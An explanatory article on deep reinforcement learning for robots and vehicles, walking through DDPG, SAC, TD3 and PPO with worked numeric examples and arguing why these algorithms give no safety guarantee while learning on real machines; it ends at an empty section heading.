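# Deep reinforcement learning for robots and vehicles, and the case for safe learning on the real machine

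## Learning to control a machine by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions and favouring those that earn more of a numerical reward, without being told the correct action in advance. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the controller. It has produced capable controllers for legged robots, robot arms and cars, in simulation and on real hardware. The standard algorithms give no assurance that a machine will operate safely while it learns, and research on safe online learning tries to provide that assurance.

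*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes a real car that learned to stay in its lane by this method. At each time step, the car's *state* consists of the image from one forward-facing camera, the current speed and the steering angle. The *action* is a pair of numbers: a steering command between −1 and 1, and a target speed in km/h that an ordinary controller converts into throttle. After each step the car receives a *reward*, a single number, which here is its forward speed. A run, or *episode*, ends when the car breaks a traffic rule, which on a real road meant that the safety driver took over. Because the reward stops at that point, the total is roughly the distance driven before the first serious mistake. The *policy* is the rule that turns the state into the next action. Here the policy is a neural network, and learning consists of adjusting the network's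 weights.

The choice of reward shapes what the car learns. Kendall and colleagues rewarded the car for the distance it travelled without an infraction, rather than for staying close to the centre of the lane, because they thought a hand-made reward would limit the system to its designer's intuition about good driving. They also noted that their reward might teach the car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain.

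Mathematically, a problem of this kind is a Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a). The transition probabilities describe the physics of the situation by giving the chance of each possible state s′ one step after the car takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. A single camera image does not quite meet this condition, since it does not show a cyclist who has just passed behind a parked van, but Kendall and colleagues found it a good enough approximation for lane following.

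*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, counts even a robot's own motors, linkages and sensors as part of the learner's environment, because the learner cannot change them at will. A learner driving a car therefore has to learn about worn tyres and slack in the steering as well as the road.

The algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

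J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the random outcomes that can occur while the car follows that policy. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A car that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

The formula has no separate term for safety. In the lane-keeping task, a car that leaves the road loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards, and discounting can make that loss very small. Suppose the car earns 1 per step and runs off the road after fifty steps. With γ at 0.9, the value Kendall and colleagues used, its return from the start is 9.95, against 10 for a car that never leaves the road. With γ at 0.99, the returns are about 39 and 100. The loss grows as the car nears the edge, so a policy can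 still learn to steer away. But the size of the loss depends on a setting that engineers tune for good learning, and is not tied to the damage a crash would do. A designer can add a penalty for crashing, which is then included in the same sum as the rewards.

### Three ways to get a policy

If engineers knew the transition probabilities exactly, a computer could work out a good policy without driving the car. For most robots, engineers know these probabilities only partly, so the algorithm has to learn from data. The data can come from a simulator, stored records or the real machine.

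Learning in a simulator is the common approach in robotics, according to Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory. The policy learns in simulation during the design phase, and engineers then transfer it to the hardware. A simulated car can crash repeatedly without damaging hardware, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that many simulated robots can run in parallel and faster than real time. However, behaviour learned in simulation can be extremely hard to transfer to the real world, according to the same survey.

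Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of records, which for the car might be logs of people driving. In the strict definition given by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the data set does not change during training, the training process never interacts with the machine, and the policy runs only once training has finished. This removes the danger of experiments on the road, but the learned policy may choose actions that the records hardly cover, and the algorithm must then estimate consequences that the records do not show. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the central danger of the approach. For example, people rarely steer towards a ditch, so their logs contain little about what happens next.

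The remaining option is online learning on the real machine, in which the policy drives the car and learns from the resulting data. This avoids errors in simulated physics, but the policy makes its mistakes in a real car. Levine and colleagues describe this kind of data collection as expensive in robotics and dangerous in autonomous driving, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a robot cannot safely crash thousands of times.

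Engineers can combine these routes. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) took policies from a simulator and continued training them on three physical robots. They consider learning from scratch on real hardware likely to be slow and highly unsafe.

Researchers use the word "online" in incompatible ways. Schoellig and colleagues use "online RL" for any method in which the learner can try actions and observe the results, whether in a simulator or on a physical system. Elsewhere in the same tutorial, "online learning" means updating a model or policy during operation. As and colleagues classify learning in a simulator as "offline". Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* mostly on simulated tasks, plus one physical cart-pole, a small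 cart that balances a hinged rod. A paper can therefore report safe online learning when most of the violations its method prevented would have happened in simulation. When the concern is harm, it is more useful to define online learning narrowly, as updating the policy from data that it collects by acting on the real machine.

### The case for safe online learning

The argument that motivates the field runs like this:

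1. Deep reinforcement learning yields strong controllers.
2. Some machines must learn, or keep learning, while they operate.
3. The algorithms learn by trying actions whose effects they do not know.
4. On a real machine, a bad action can cause harm.
5. Therefore, such machines need learning methods that respect safety limits from the first action.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) argued for safe learning in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, using three examples. A data-centre cooling system must keep temperatures and pressures below set thresholds, a robot must not exceed limits on its joint angles and torques, and an autonomous vehicle must keep a minimum distance from obstacles. They wrote that reinforcement learning is incompatible with such uses unless engineers can ensure safe operation from the first moment of deployment. A penalty in the reward does not solve the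 problem, they explained, because an algorithm that starts with a random policy has to break the limit often enough for the penalty to affect what it learns.

A year later, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) used the argument in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* to explain why reinforcement learning had had limited success outside simulation. They named the lack of safety guarantees during learning as one main reason, and wrote that real systems would "fail or break before an optimal controller can be learned". They granted premise 1 for two algorithms, TRPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a 2015 algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles. Both had learned good controllers on benchmark problems, but neither guaranteed safety. According to Cheng and colleagues, no other algorithm that learns without a model of the machine did so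 either.

Researchers still put the case in much the same terms. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a particularly strong form of premise 3. They argue that as long as the machine's dynamics are uncertain, so are the consequences of any action, which makes every interaction an experiment that may end in catastrophic failure. On this view, a car that follows its current best guess on an unfamiliar surface is experimenting, even without the random variation that algorithms add in order to explore. *SEVI* (2026), which describes a method for robots that learn on their own hardware, adds that learning on real machines now needs less data than it did, which leaves reducing unsafe interactions as a central remaining challenge.

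Premise 2 gets less attention than the others. Dalal and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues assume that the algorithm will run on hardware and ask how to make that safe. As and colleagues do argue for it. They say that simulators are imperfect, that real robot data are costly, and that a policy that does not adapt on the machine can be only as good as its designers' prior knowledge. They conclude that future robots must learn online as tasks become more complex. This is a forecast, and they acknowledge that most existing systems learn entirely in a simulator or from fixed data. They also say that simulation often gives excellent results, especially for walking robots, whose movements are easier to simulate accurately.

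Premises 1 to 4 each need testing, because each could hold for some machines and fail for others. A controller that does well on a benchmark may do badly on a wet road. Premise 2 is false wherever training in simulation is good enough. The strength of premise 3 depends on how much the engineers know before the machine starts to move. The strength of premise 4 depends on the machine, because a 500 kg car that runs into a ditch can do harm that a toy cart dropping its pole cannot. The conclusion also relies on an unstated premise, that no protection outside the learning algorithm is good enough. Kendall and colleagues put a safety driver in the car, and if a person can reliably catch the algorithm's mistakes, the algorithm may not need to avoid them all.

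### What "safe" can mean

The conclusion uses the phrase "respect limits", by which researchers mean at least three things. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks them by strength. All three start with a safety constraint, a stated limit on a measurable quantity. For the car, let c be its distance from the centre of the lane minus the largest distance allowed. The car obeys the constraint when c ≤ 0, and each time c rises above zero counts as a violation.

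The strongest meaning is that no violation ever happens: c ≤ 0 at every step.

A weaker meaning is that the constraint holds with at least a stated probability: Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p. Brunke and colleagues apply this condition to each time step. If the car chooses an action ten times a second and p is 0.99, the condition allows an average of six violating steps a minute. Applying the same 0.99 to a whole drive would be far stricter, because 99 drives in 100 would have to pass without any violation.

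The weakest of the three is that violations are few on average. Here each violation carries a cost, and the expected total over a run must stay within a budget d:

E[ cost₀ + cost₁ + cost₂ + … ] ≤ d

With a cost of 1 per violation and a budget of 0.1 per drive, a thousand drives may contain a hundred violations, whether spread thinly or concentrated in a few drives. As *Physical AI* (2026) notes, meeting such a budget does not guarantee safety on any individual run. Dalal and colleagues rejected this kind of constraint for that reason, since their machines had to stay within limits in every state they visited. Brunke and colleagues put methods that use it in their lowest category, along with those that only penalise violations and promise no bound. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft constraint, which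 the algorithm weighs in its objective while remaining free to explore every action.

A guarantee can also combine different meanings of "safe". Vignola and colleagues prove that their method is safe "with high probability" throughout learning, meaning that the expected cost in each episode very probably stays within a bound. This does not mean that the robot will very probably never break a limit.

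When a safety guarantee holds matters as much as how strong it is. Vignola and colleagues point out that many algorithms that work with a cost budget satisfy it only once learning has converged, and may exceed it before then. Such algorithms are of little use for a car that has to learn on the road. Conclusion 5 calls for a guarantee during learning, meaning a proof, under stated assumptions, that the constraints hold from the first action on the machine, either always or with a stated probability.

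Any such proof has to rest on assumptions. Vignola and colleagues observe that the problem is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe on a machine they know nothing about. Brunke and colleagues likewise hold that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. The car's engineers would have to start with something, perhaps a rough model of how the car responds to steering, with a bound on the model's error, or an existing controller that can reliably bring the car to a stop. If the model's error exceeds that bound, the proof no longer applies to their car.

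## How DDPG learns a controller

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is one of the two algorithms that, according to Cheng and colleagues, learn good controllers but don't guarantee safety. An earlier algorithm, deep Q-learning, had learned to play Atari video games. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues developed DDPG in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) to extend deep Q-learning to machines with motors.

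Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the *action value* Q(s, a), the expected discounted return if the machine takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. To act, the program compares the values of all available actions and takes the one with the highest value. This is easy with a joystick that has only a few positions.

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so finding the best one would need a separate search at every time step. Lillicrap and colleagues judged such a search too slow with large networks. Each control could be limited to a few settings, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of controls. An arm with seven joints and three settings per joint (push one way, do nothing, push the other way) already has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. With eleven settings per joint, it has about 19.5 million. Treating these as separate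 options also discards the information that neighbouring settings do nearly the same thing.

DDPG avoids the search by using two networks. The *critic*, Q(s, a), takes a state and an action and estimates the return. The *actor*, μ(s), is the policy, which turns a state directly into one action, such as a steering command of 0.10. The critic's estimates show which way to adjust the actor. David Silver and colleagues published the underlying method in 2014, and Lillicrap and colleagues later made it work with large neural networks.

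### The steps of the algorithm

At each time step, the machine acts once and the program updates both networks once.

The action is the actor's output plus exploration noise, a = μ(s) + x. Without noise, the actor would always give the same action in the same state, and the critic would get no data about the alternatives. The noise follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk that keeps drifting back towards a central value:

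x′ = x + θ(m − x) + σε

Here x is the current noise value, x′ is the next one, m is the central value (zero here), and ε is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant θ sets how fast the noise returns to m, and σ sets the size of the random changes. Lillicrap and colleagues used θ = 0.15 and σ = 0.2 for their physics tasks. With those values, noise of 0.30 shrinks to 0.255 at the next step, before the new random change is added.

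The noise therefore tends to push the same way for several steps in a row. This suits machines with momentum, since independent pushes to the left and right would mostly cancel out before a heavy car changed course. The noise is also large, with a standard deviation that settles at about 0.38 on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). Lillicrap and colleagues initialised the actor to give outputs close to zero, so a car with these settings would at first steer almost entirely by noise.

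The program then stores the *transition* (the state, action, reward and next state) in a *replay buffer* that holds the latest million transitions. For each update it draws a random batch of them, 64 in most of the 2015 experiments. The usual training methods assume independent samples, but consecutive moments of driving are much alike. Drawing at random from a long history reduces this problem. The buffer also lets the program use each transition many times. DDPG can learn from old transitions because it is *off-policy*, meaning that the data may come from a policy other than the one it is improving. An *on-policy* algorithm needs fresh data from the current policy.

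For each transition in the batch, the program computes a target for the critic:

y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′))

The target is the reward the machine received plus the discounted value of what comes next. That second part is itself an estimate, from slowly changing copies of the two networks, written Q′ and μ′. If the episode ended at this transition, no more reward follows and the target is just r. The program then adjusts the critic to reduce the average squared gap between its estimates and the targets, over a batch of N transitions:

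L = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ))²

Next comes the actor. Let w stand for its weights. The program needs to know how the expected return J changes as w changes, and the chain rule splits this into two factors:

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ [∂Q(sᵢ, a)/∂a at a = μ(sᵢ)] × [∂μ(sᵢ)/∂w]

The first factor is the critic's estimate of how the return would change if the action changed slightly. The second is how the action would change if the policy's weights changed slightly. Their product shows how to change the weights so that the critic's estimate rises. Silver and colleagues proved that this formula gives the true gradient of the policy's performance, but Lillicrap and colleagues note that learning is no longer guaranteed to converge when neural networks are used.

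Finally, the copies move a small way towards the networks they track:

w′ ← τw + (1 − τ)w′, with τ = 0.001

If a weight is 0.50 in the critic and 0.40 in its copy, one update moves the copy's weight to 0.4001. If the critic stayed fixed, the copy would need about 700 updates to close half the gap. This delay matters because a critic that supplied its own targets would shift them each time it changed, and its estimates could diverge. When Lillicrap and colleagues removed the copies, learning was very poor in many of their tasks.

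### One update with numbers

Suppose a car has drifted slightly to the right of its lane, and positive steering commands turn it right. The actor outputs 0.10 and the noise adds −0.15, so the car steers slightly left, at −0.05. It stays on the road and receives a reward of 1.

Later, the program draws this transition from the buffer. The target networks value the next state at 10, so with γ = 0.99 the target is

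y = 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9

If the critic estimated a value of 10.5 for steering at −0.05, the estimate was 0.4 too low, and the update raises it. A car that never leaves the road has a value of 100, so a value of 10 suggests that learning is at an early stage or that the car is about to run off the road.

The actor's update uses the action the actor would choose now, 0.10, rather than the stored action. Suppose the critic's slope at that action is −2, so steering further right lowers the estimated return. Suppose also that a small increase in one of the actor's weights increases the steering command by half as much. The product of these two slopes is −2 × 0.5 = −1, so the weight should go down. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.01. This lowers the steering command by 0.005, from 0.10 to 0.095, so the car steers slightly further left in this situation.

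A real update averages over the whole batch and changes all of the actor's weights together. Lillicrap and colleagues also used a much smaller learning rate for the actor, 0.0001. The critic alone determines the direction of the change. If the critic's slope had the wrong sign, the same update would turn the car further right, and the error would last until new data corrected the critic.

### The results in 2015

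Lillicrap and colleagues tested DDPG on more than 20 tasks in a physics simulator and on TORCS, a racing game in which the program controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. They used the same hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before learning starts, for every task, except that they changed the noise for TORCS. They trained five times on each task, for at most 2.5 million steps per run.

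On the physics tasks, a score of 0 matches random actions and a score of 1 matches a planner that knows the exact physics. The planner looked only 250 to 600 milliseconds ahead, so a learned policy could score above 1. TORCS scores are raw rewards, based on speed along the track with a penalty for collisions. The table gives some of the results for learning from exact measurements, such as joint angles, and for learning from images alone.

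| Task | Average, measurements | Best, measurements | Average, images | Best, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.06 |
| Run with a cheetah-like body | 0.90 | 1.21 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Walk on two legs | 0.71 | 1.57 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| Hit a ball to a target with a seven-joint arm | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Balance two poles, one on top of the other | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
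| Drive in TORCS (raw score) | −393 | 1,840 | −402 | 1,876 |

The results were impressive for a single algorithm with almost no tuning for each task, but the average score was often far below the best. In TORCS, the algorithm learned to complete a lap in some runs but learned nothing sensible in others. If the average of five runs includes the best score of 1,840, the other four averaged about −950. An older version of the algorithm, without the slow copies, had a higher best score in TORCS (1,962) but a much worse average (−911), so an algorithm's best score can be a poor guide to its usual performance.

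The runs of a task shared the same settings, so their results differ because of chance, such as random starting weights and noise. An engineer using a simulator can make five runs and keep the best policy, but on a real car each failed run means hours of bad driving, so the average result and the worst run matter more.

Later tests confirmed that DDPG was unreliable. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared it with several other algorithms, scoring each by its average return over the whole of training. DDPG came first on a running task called Half-Cheetah, with a score of 2,149, but its standard deviation was 703. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy, scored 1,914 with a standard deviation of 120. On a two-legged walking task, DDPG scored 318, while the best algorithm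 scored 1,383. The comparison was somewhat unfair to DDPG, because Duan and colleagues used its published settings but searched for good settings for most of the others. They also found that a DDPG policy could get significantly worse during training, which matters for a machine that is operating while it learns.

Even averages over five runs can mislead. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) ran DDPG ten times with identical, tuned settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed. They could not get stable results from DDPG on either of their two tasks, and they recommended averaging more than five runs. They also noted that some published software includes a tool for finding the random seed (the number that determines all the random choices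 in a run) that gives the best results.

### Soft actor-critic

In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) described DDPG as efficient with data but extremely brittle, and proposed an alternative called soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC keeps the replay buffer, the critic and the slow copies. The main change is to the actor, which outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. The distribution is typically a bell curve with a mean and a spread, and the machine draws its action from it.

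SAC also changes the goal. It maximises reward plus a bonus for staying random:

J(π) = E[ Σ ( r(s, a) + αH(π(· | s)) ) ]

H is the *entropy* of the distribution, a measure of how spread out the actions are. The *temperature* α sets how much randomness counts relative to reward, and setting α = 0 gives the ordinary goal.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, refined the method later that year. Their version trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, a technique from another successor to DDPG, TD3, that counters the critic's tendency to overestimate. The target becomes

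y = r + γ[ min(Q′₁(s′, a′), Q′₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

where a′ is an action drawn from the current policy. To continue the earlier example, suppose the two slow critics give 10 and 10.6, α is 0.2 and log π(a′ | s′) is −0.5. The lower value is 10 and the randomness bonus is 0.1, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10.1, or about 11.0. The actor's update raises the same combination of estimated return and randomness.

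The refined version also tunes α automatically to meet a target level of entropy that the engineer chooses. If the policy is less random than the target on average, α rises and makes randomness more valuable, and if it is more random, α falls. Because the target applies only to the average, the policy can act almost predictably where one action is clearly best and vary more elsewhere. DDPG's noise does not adapt to the state in this way. In both algorithms, however, the amount of exploration does not depend on how much damage an action could do.

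SAC was much more dependable than DDPG in tests by Haarnoja and colleagues. In simulation, DDPG made no progress on a four-legged task called Ant or on two versions of a humanoid task, while SAC learned all three. With SAC, a small four-legged physical robot learned to walk in about two hours, without any training in simulation. A robot hand learned to turn a valve in three hours when it received the valve's position directly, compared with 7.4 hours in earlier work that used proximal policy optimization (PPO).

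### Which algorithms are in use now

PPO has since become the usual choice for training in simulation. It is on-policy: it collects a batch of data with the current policy, improves the policy and then discards the data. Its objective limits the size of each change:

E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A ) ]

The *advantage* A measures how much better an action was than expected. The ratio ρ is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's, and ε is now a fixed limit. "Clip" replaces any value outside the stated range with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely in one round of updates brings no further gain.

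Discarding data is wasteful, but a simulator can easily replace it by running thousands of robots at once. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, call PPO the de facto standard for policies that move from simulation to real robots, and say popular training software often supports no other algorithm. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes PPO similarly. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) chooses PPO for its wide use in earlier work, its speed when many simulations run in parallel, and its ability to handle images.

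Direct comparisons are less clear. In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to copy 13 recorded human motions, with 65 runs per algorithm. PPO reached a return of about 1,530, SAC about 1,260 and TD3 about 1,080. Episodes lasted about equally long under all three, so the difference probably comes from how closely the robot copied the motions rather than how soon it failed. This is one reason their software uses PPO by default.

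On the other hand, *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) reports that SAC succeeded in 78.6% of attempts on average on a simulated space robot with two arms, while PPO succeeded in 7.4%. PPO still did badly with 12.5 times as much training.

Tuning explains part of the disagreement. Al-Hafez and colleagues used the same settings file for all three algorithms. Seo and colleagues found that a straightforward version of SAC was unstable when training humanoids in thousands of parallel simulations, but worked well after careful changes. Their tuned versions of SAC and TD3 trained humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics processor, much faster than PPO.

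*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success with a redesigned SAC that uses larger networks and far fewer updates. It did about as well as PPO on simpler robots and clearly better on robot hands and humanoids. On a real humanoid, its policy could walk on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training in simulation, compared with about three hours for PPO. Climbing stairs took about four hours of training, compared with nearly 20 for PPO. PPO thus seems to be the default in large part because it is easy to use, and well-tuned versions of SAC can now beat it even in simulation.

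On real hardware, SAC and related algorithms already have the advantage. A physical robot produces data slowly, so an algorithm that discards data needs more time on the robot. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) describes PPO's need for large amounts of data as tolerable in simulation but a critical bottleneck on hardware. As and colleagues note that off-policy algorithms often need about ten times less data, and they used SAC for most of their more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car. *The Open Ant* (2026) also used SAC to train two versions of a physical walking robot. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning* (2026) proposes a modified SAC for several real robots and compares it mainly with other off-policy methods.

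DDPG now appears mostly as a baseline or as the basis for newer algorithms. *Task-Aware Morphology Optimization of Planar Manipulators via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes it alongside SAC and PPO, but to choose the proportions of a robot arm rather than to control one. According to *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026), a 2023 method scaled DDPG up to massive parallel simulation, but its developers did not test it on a real robot. Kim and colleagues tested a DDPG-based method on camera images and found that it learned from little data but failed to converge on several tasks.

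### Are the controllers strong?

Across the field, results on real machines now support premise 1, that deep reinforcement learning yields strong controllers. A humanoid trained by Kim and colleagues climbed stairs with dimensions it had not encountered in training, and one trained by Seo and colleagues danced for more than two minutes. The premise is much weaker for DDPG, which produced some excellent policies in simulation, but an engineer could not count on any particular run to produce one.

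The scores also leave out what happened during learning. Lillicrap and colleagues switched off the exploration noise when they tested a policy, which is a fair way to measure what it has learned, but a vehicle learning on the road would drive with the noise on. At ten actions a second, 2.5 million steps would take about 69 hours of driving, much of it with a poor policy. Newer algorithms can need far more data when they train in simulation. Kim and colleagues gave their method 50 million steps on each task in the fastest simulators, and PPO 200 million. A single robot acting 50 times a second would need about 12 days for the first and 46 for the second.

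A controller that works well in simulation may also do worse on the real machine. In tests by As and colleagues, all three robots performed worse on hardware than in simulation. The arm reached the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the race car overshot its parking place. The four-legged robot is weaker evidence, because they had deliberately restricted its training in simulation. About ten minutes of further learning with SAC on the real arm brought its success rate close to perfect.

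Premise 1 therefore holds, but it supports the argument less than it first appears to. Most of the strongest controllers learned in simulation, where a fall does no damage, so their success does not show that a robot needs to learn on the real machine. The arm that learned to grasp the cube is better evidence of that need, because it became reliable only after practising on the real cube.

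## Why the algorithm gives no safety guarantee while it learns

DDPG does not check whether an action is safe before the motors carry it out. An unsafe action can therefore cause harm from the first step, and more data or better value estimates remove only some of the danger.

### The first policy and its noise

DDPG's untrained actor gives outputs close to zero, so a car would drive straight ahead whatever the camera shows, and would fail at the first bend. Other algorithms begin with more erratic actions. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced TD3 in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. They used a purely exploratory policy for the first 10,000 steps on two of their simulated tasks and for the first 1,000 on the rest. At ten actions a second, 10,000 steps would be nearly 17 minutes of random driving.

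DDPG then adds its noise, whose long-run standard deviation of about 0.38 follows from the published settings, θ = 0.15 and σ = 0.2. With one update of the noise per action, the formula becomes

x′ = 0.85x + 0.2ε

In the long run the variance V of the noise stops changing, so V = 0.85²V + 0.2². Solving for V gives 0.144, and the standard deviation is its square root:

σ / √(1 − (1 − θ)²) = 0.2 / √(1 − 0.7225) ≈ 0.38

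Suppose a car drives at 5 metres a second (18 km/h) along a straight lane and chooses ten actions a second. A steering command of 1 makes it follow a circle with a radius of 10 metres, and smaller commands curve its path proportionally less. It starts in the centre of the lane, pointing straight ahead, with 0.85 metres to spare on each side. The untrained actor outputs zero throughout, so the steering comes entirely from the noise.

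If the noise starts at 0.38 to the right and fades by 15% a step, with no new random changes, the car is 0.92 metres to the right after two seconds, outside its lane. If the same push had lasted only one step, the car would have moved 0.19 metres.

With the random changes included and the noise already at its long-run size, the car's sideways position after two seconds has a standard deviation of 1.41 metres, compared with 0.51 metres for independent noise of the same size. The chance that the car is outside its lane at that point is about 55% with DDPG's noise and about 9% with independent noise.

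Common software makes the pushes last even longer. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) uses the noise settings of a widely used program that advances the noise by 0.01 time units per action instead of 1. With σ = 0.2, the long-run spread is still about 0.37, but a push takes about 460 steps to fade by half, instead of about four as in the example. The noise also takes much longer to build up from zero.

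Engineers can choose gentler noise, and often should. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG's correlated noise did not improve performance, so they used independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes later experiments that favoured an intermediate amount of correlation. Hollenstein and colleagues found that reducing the noise as training progressed generally improved the learned policy, although most of the software they looked at lacked this option.

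Some tasks need strong, sustained pushes from the exploration noise. In the Mountain-Car test, a weak car has to swing back and forth to get out of a valley. Learning succeeded with correlated noise and failed with independent noise, even though driving the car with either noise alone produced similar returns. With too little exploration, the car can end up learning to stand still, because that incurs no penalty. An engineer who turns the noise down to protect a real car may therefore also prevent it from learning the task.

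### Values for untried actions

The critic learns from the actions in the replay buffer, so its value for any other action is an extrapolation. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistake *extrapolation error* and traces how it spreads. The critic's target includes the value of the action that the actor would choose in the next state. If the buffer contains nothing like that action, that value is a guess, and training copies the guess into the values of states that the car has visited.

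If a car has only steered gently, its critic still assigns a value to a sharp swerve, and that value can be far too high because the data includes no sharp swerves to correct it.

Researchers have usually regarded this as a problem for offline learning. According to *For SALE* (2023), the usual reasoning is that an online learner tries the actions its policy chooses and so collects the data that correct the critic. But the same paper reports extrapolation error in its own experiments with a method that greatly enlarged the critic's description of each action. More importantly for a real car, online learning corrects the critic by having the car perform the overrated action, which could be a swerve into oncoming traffic.

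Lillicrap and colleagues compared their trained critics' estimates with the returns that the policies earned in test runs. The estimates were accurate on simple tasks such as the pendulum and less accurate on harder ones, though DDPG could still learn good policies there. A critic's values can therefore be accurate enough for learning a high-scoring policy but too unreliable for ruling out a crash.

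### Overestimation in DDPG and the repairs in TD3

The actor makes the critic's errors worse, because its updates move it towards actions the critic rates highly. Suppose two steering commands each have a true value of 10, and the critic's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. In three cases out of four at least one estimate is too high, so the higher estimate is 10.5 on average. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore favours overrated actions, even when the critic's errors average zero.

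DDPG adjusts the actor a little at a time instead of comparing actions in this way. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the same bias still arises, under some assumptions about the critic and the size of the update. Compared with an actor update that follows the true slope, one that follows the critic's slope raises the critic's estimate at least as much but raises the true return no more.

They then measured the bias while DDPG trained on two simulated tasks, Hopper (one leg) and Walker2d (two legs). They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the discounted return the current policy actually earned, averaged over 1,000 episodes starting from states in the replay buffer. DDPG's estimates were clearly too high on both tasks.

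Small errors can add up to a large bias because each target contains an earlier estimate. If every step adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction and γ is 0.99, the total error approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Fujimoto and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which the critic overestimates the value of a bad action, the actor selects it more often, and the worse policy leads to worse estimates.

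TD3, short for twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient, makes three changes to DDPG. It trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, the technique that SAC borrowed. It adds a little noise to the action in the target, so that a narrow spike in the critic's estimates has less effect. And it updates the actor only once for every two updates of the critics, which gives the critics time to reduce their errors. The target becomes

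y = r + γ min( Q′₁(s′, ã), Q′₂(s′, ã) ), with ã = μ′(s′) + noise

The noise in the target has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the program limits it to ±0.5. It is separate from the exploration noise, which changes how the machine moves.

The table gives the highest average return over ten runs of a million steps. The middle column shows results for DDPG with the improved network design and settings that Fujimoto and colleagues also used for TD3.

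| Task | Standard DDPG | Re-tuned DDPG | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 3,306 | 8,577 | 9,637 |
| Hopper | 2,020 | 1,860 | 3,564 |
| Walker2d | 1,844 | 3,098 | 4,683 |
| Ant | 1,005 | 889 | 4,372 |

The lower estimate mattered more on some tasks than on others. Without it, TD3's final score on Ant fell from about 4,185 to 850, while its score on Half-Cheetah rose slightly.

These large improvements in performance do not guarantee safety. Fujimoto and colleagues note that each update reduces the critic's error on a small batch of transitions, with no guarantee about its errors elsewhere. The two critics share a buffer and a target, so both can overrate an action missing from the buffer.

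Taking the lower estimate can also make the critics underestimate the value of actions, an effect that *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) tries to correct. Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation, because the actor tends to avoid underrated actions and so does not spread the error. In a car, though, the action it avoids might be emergency braking. Even a perfect critic would estimate the expected return, not the chance that the next action breaks a safety limit.

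### Updates that undo earlier learning

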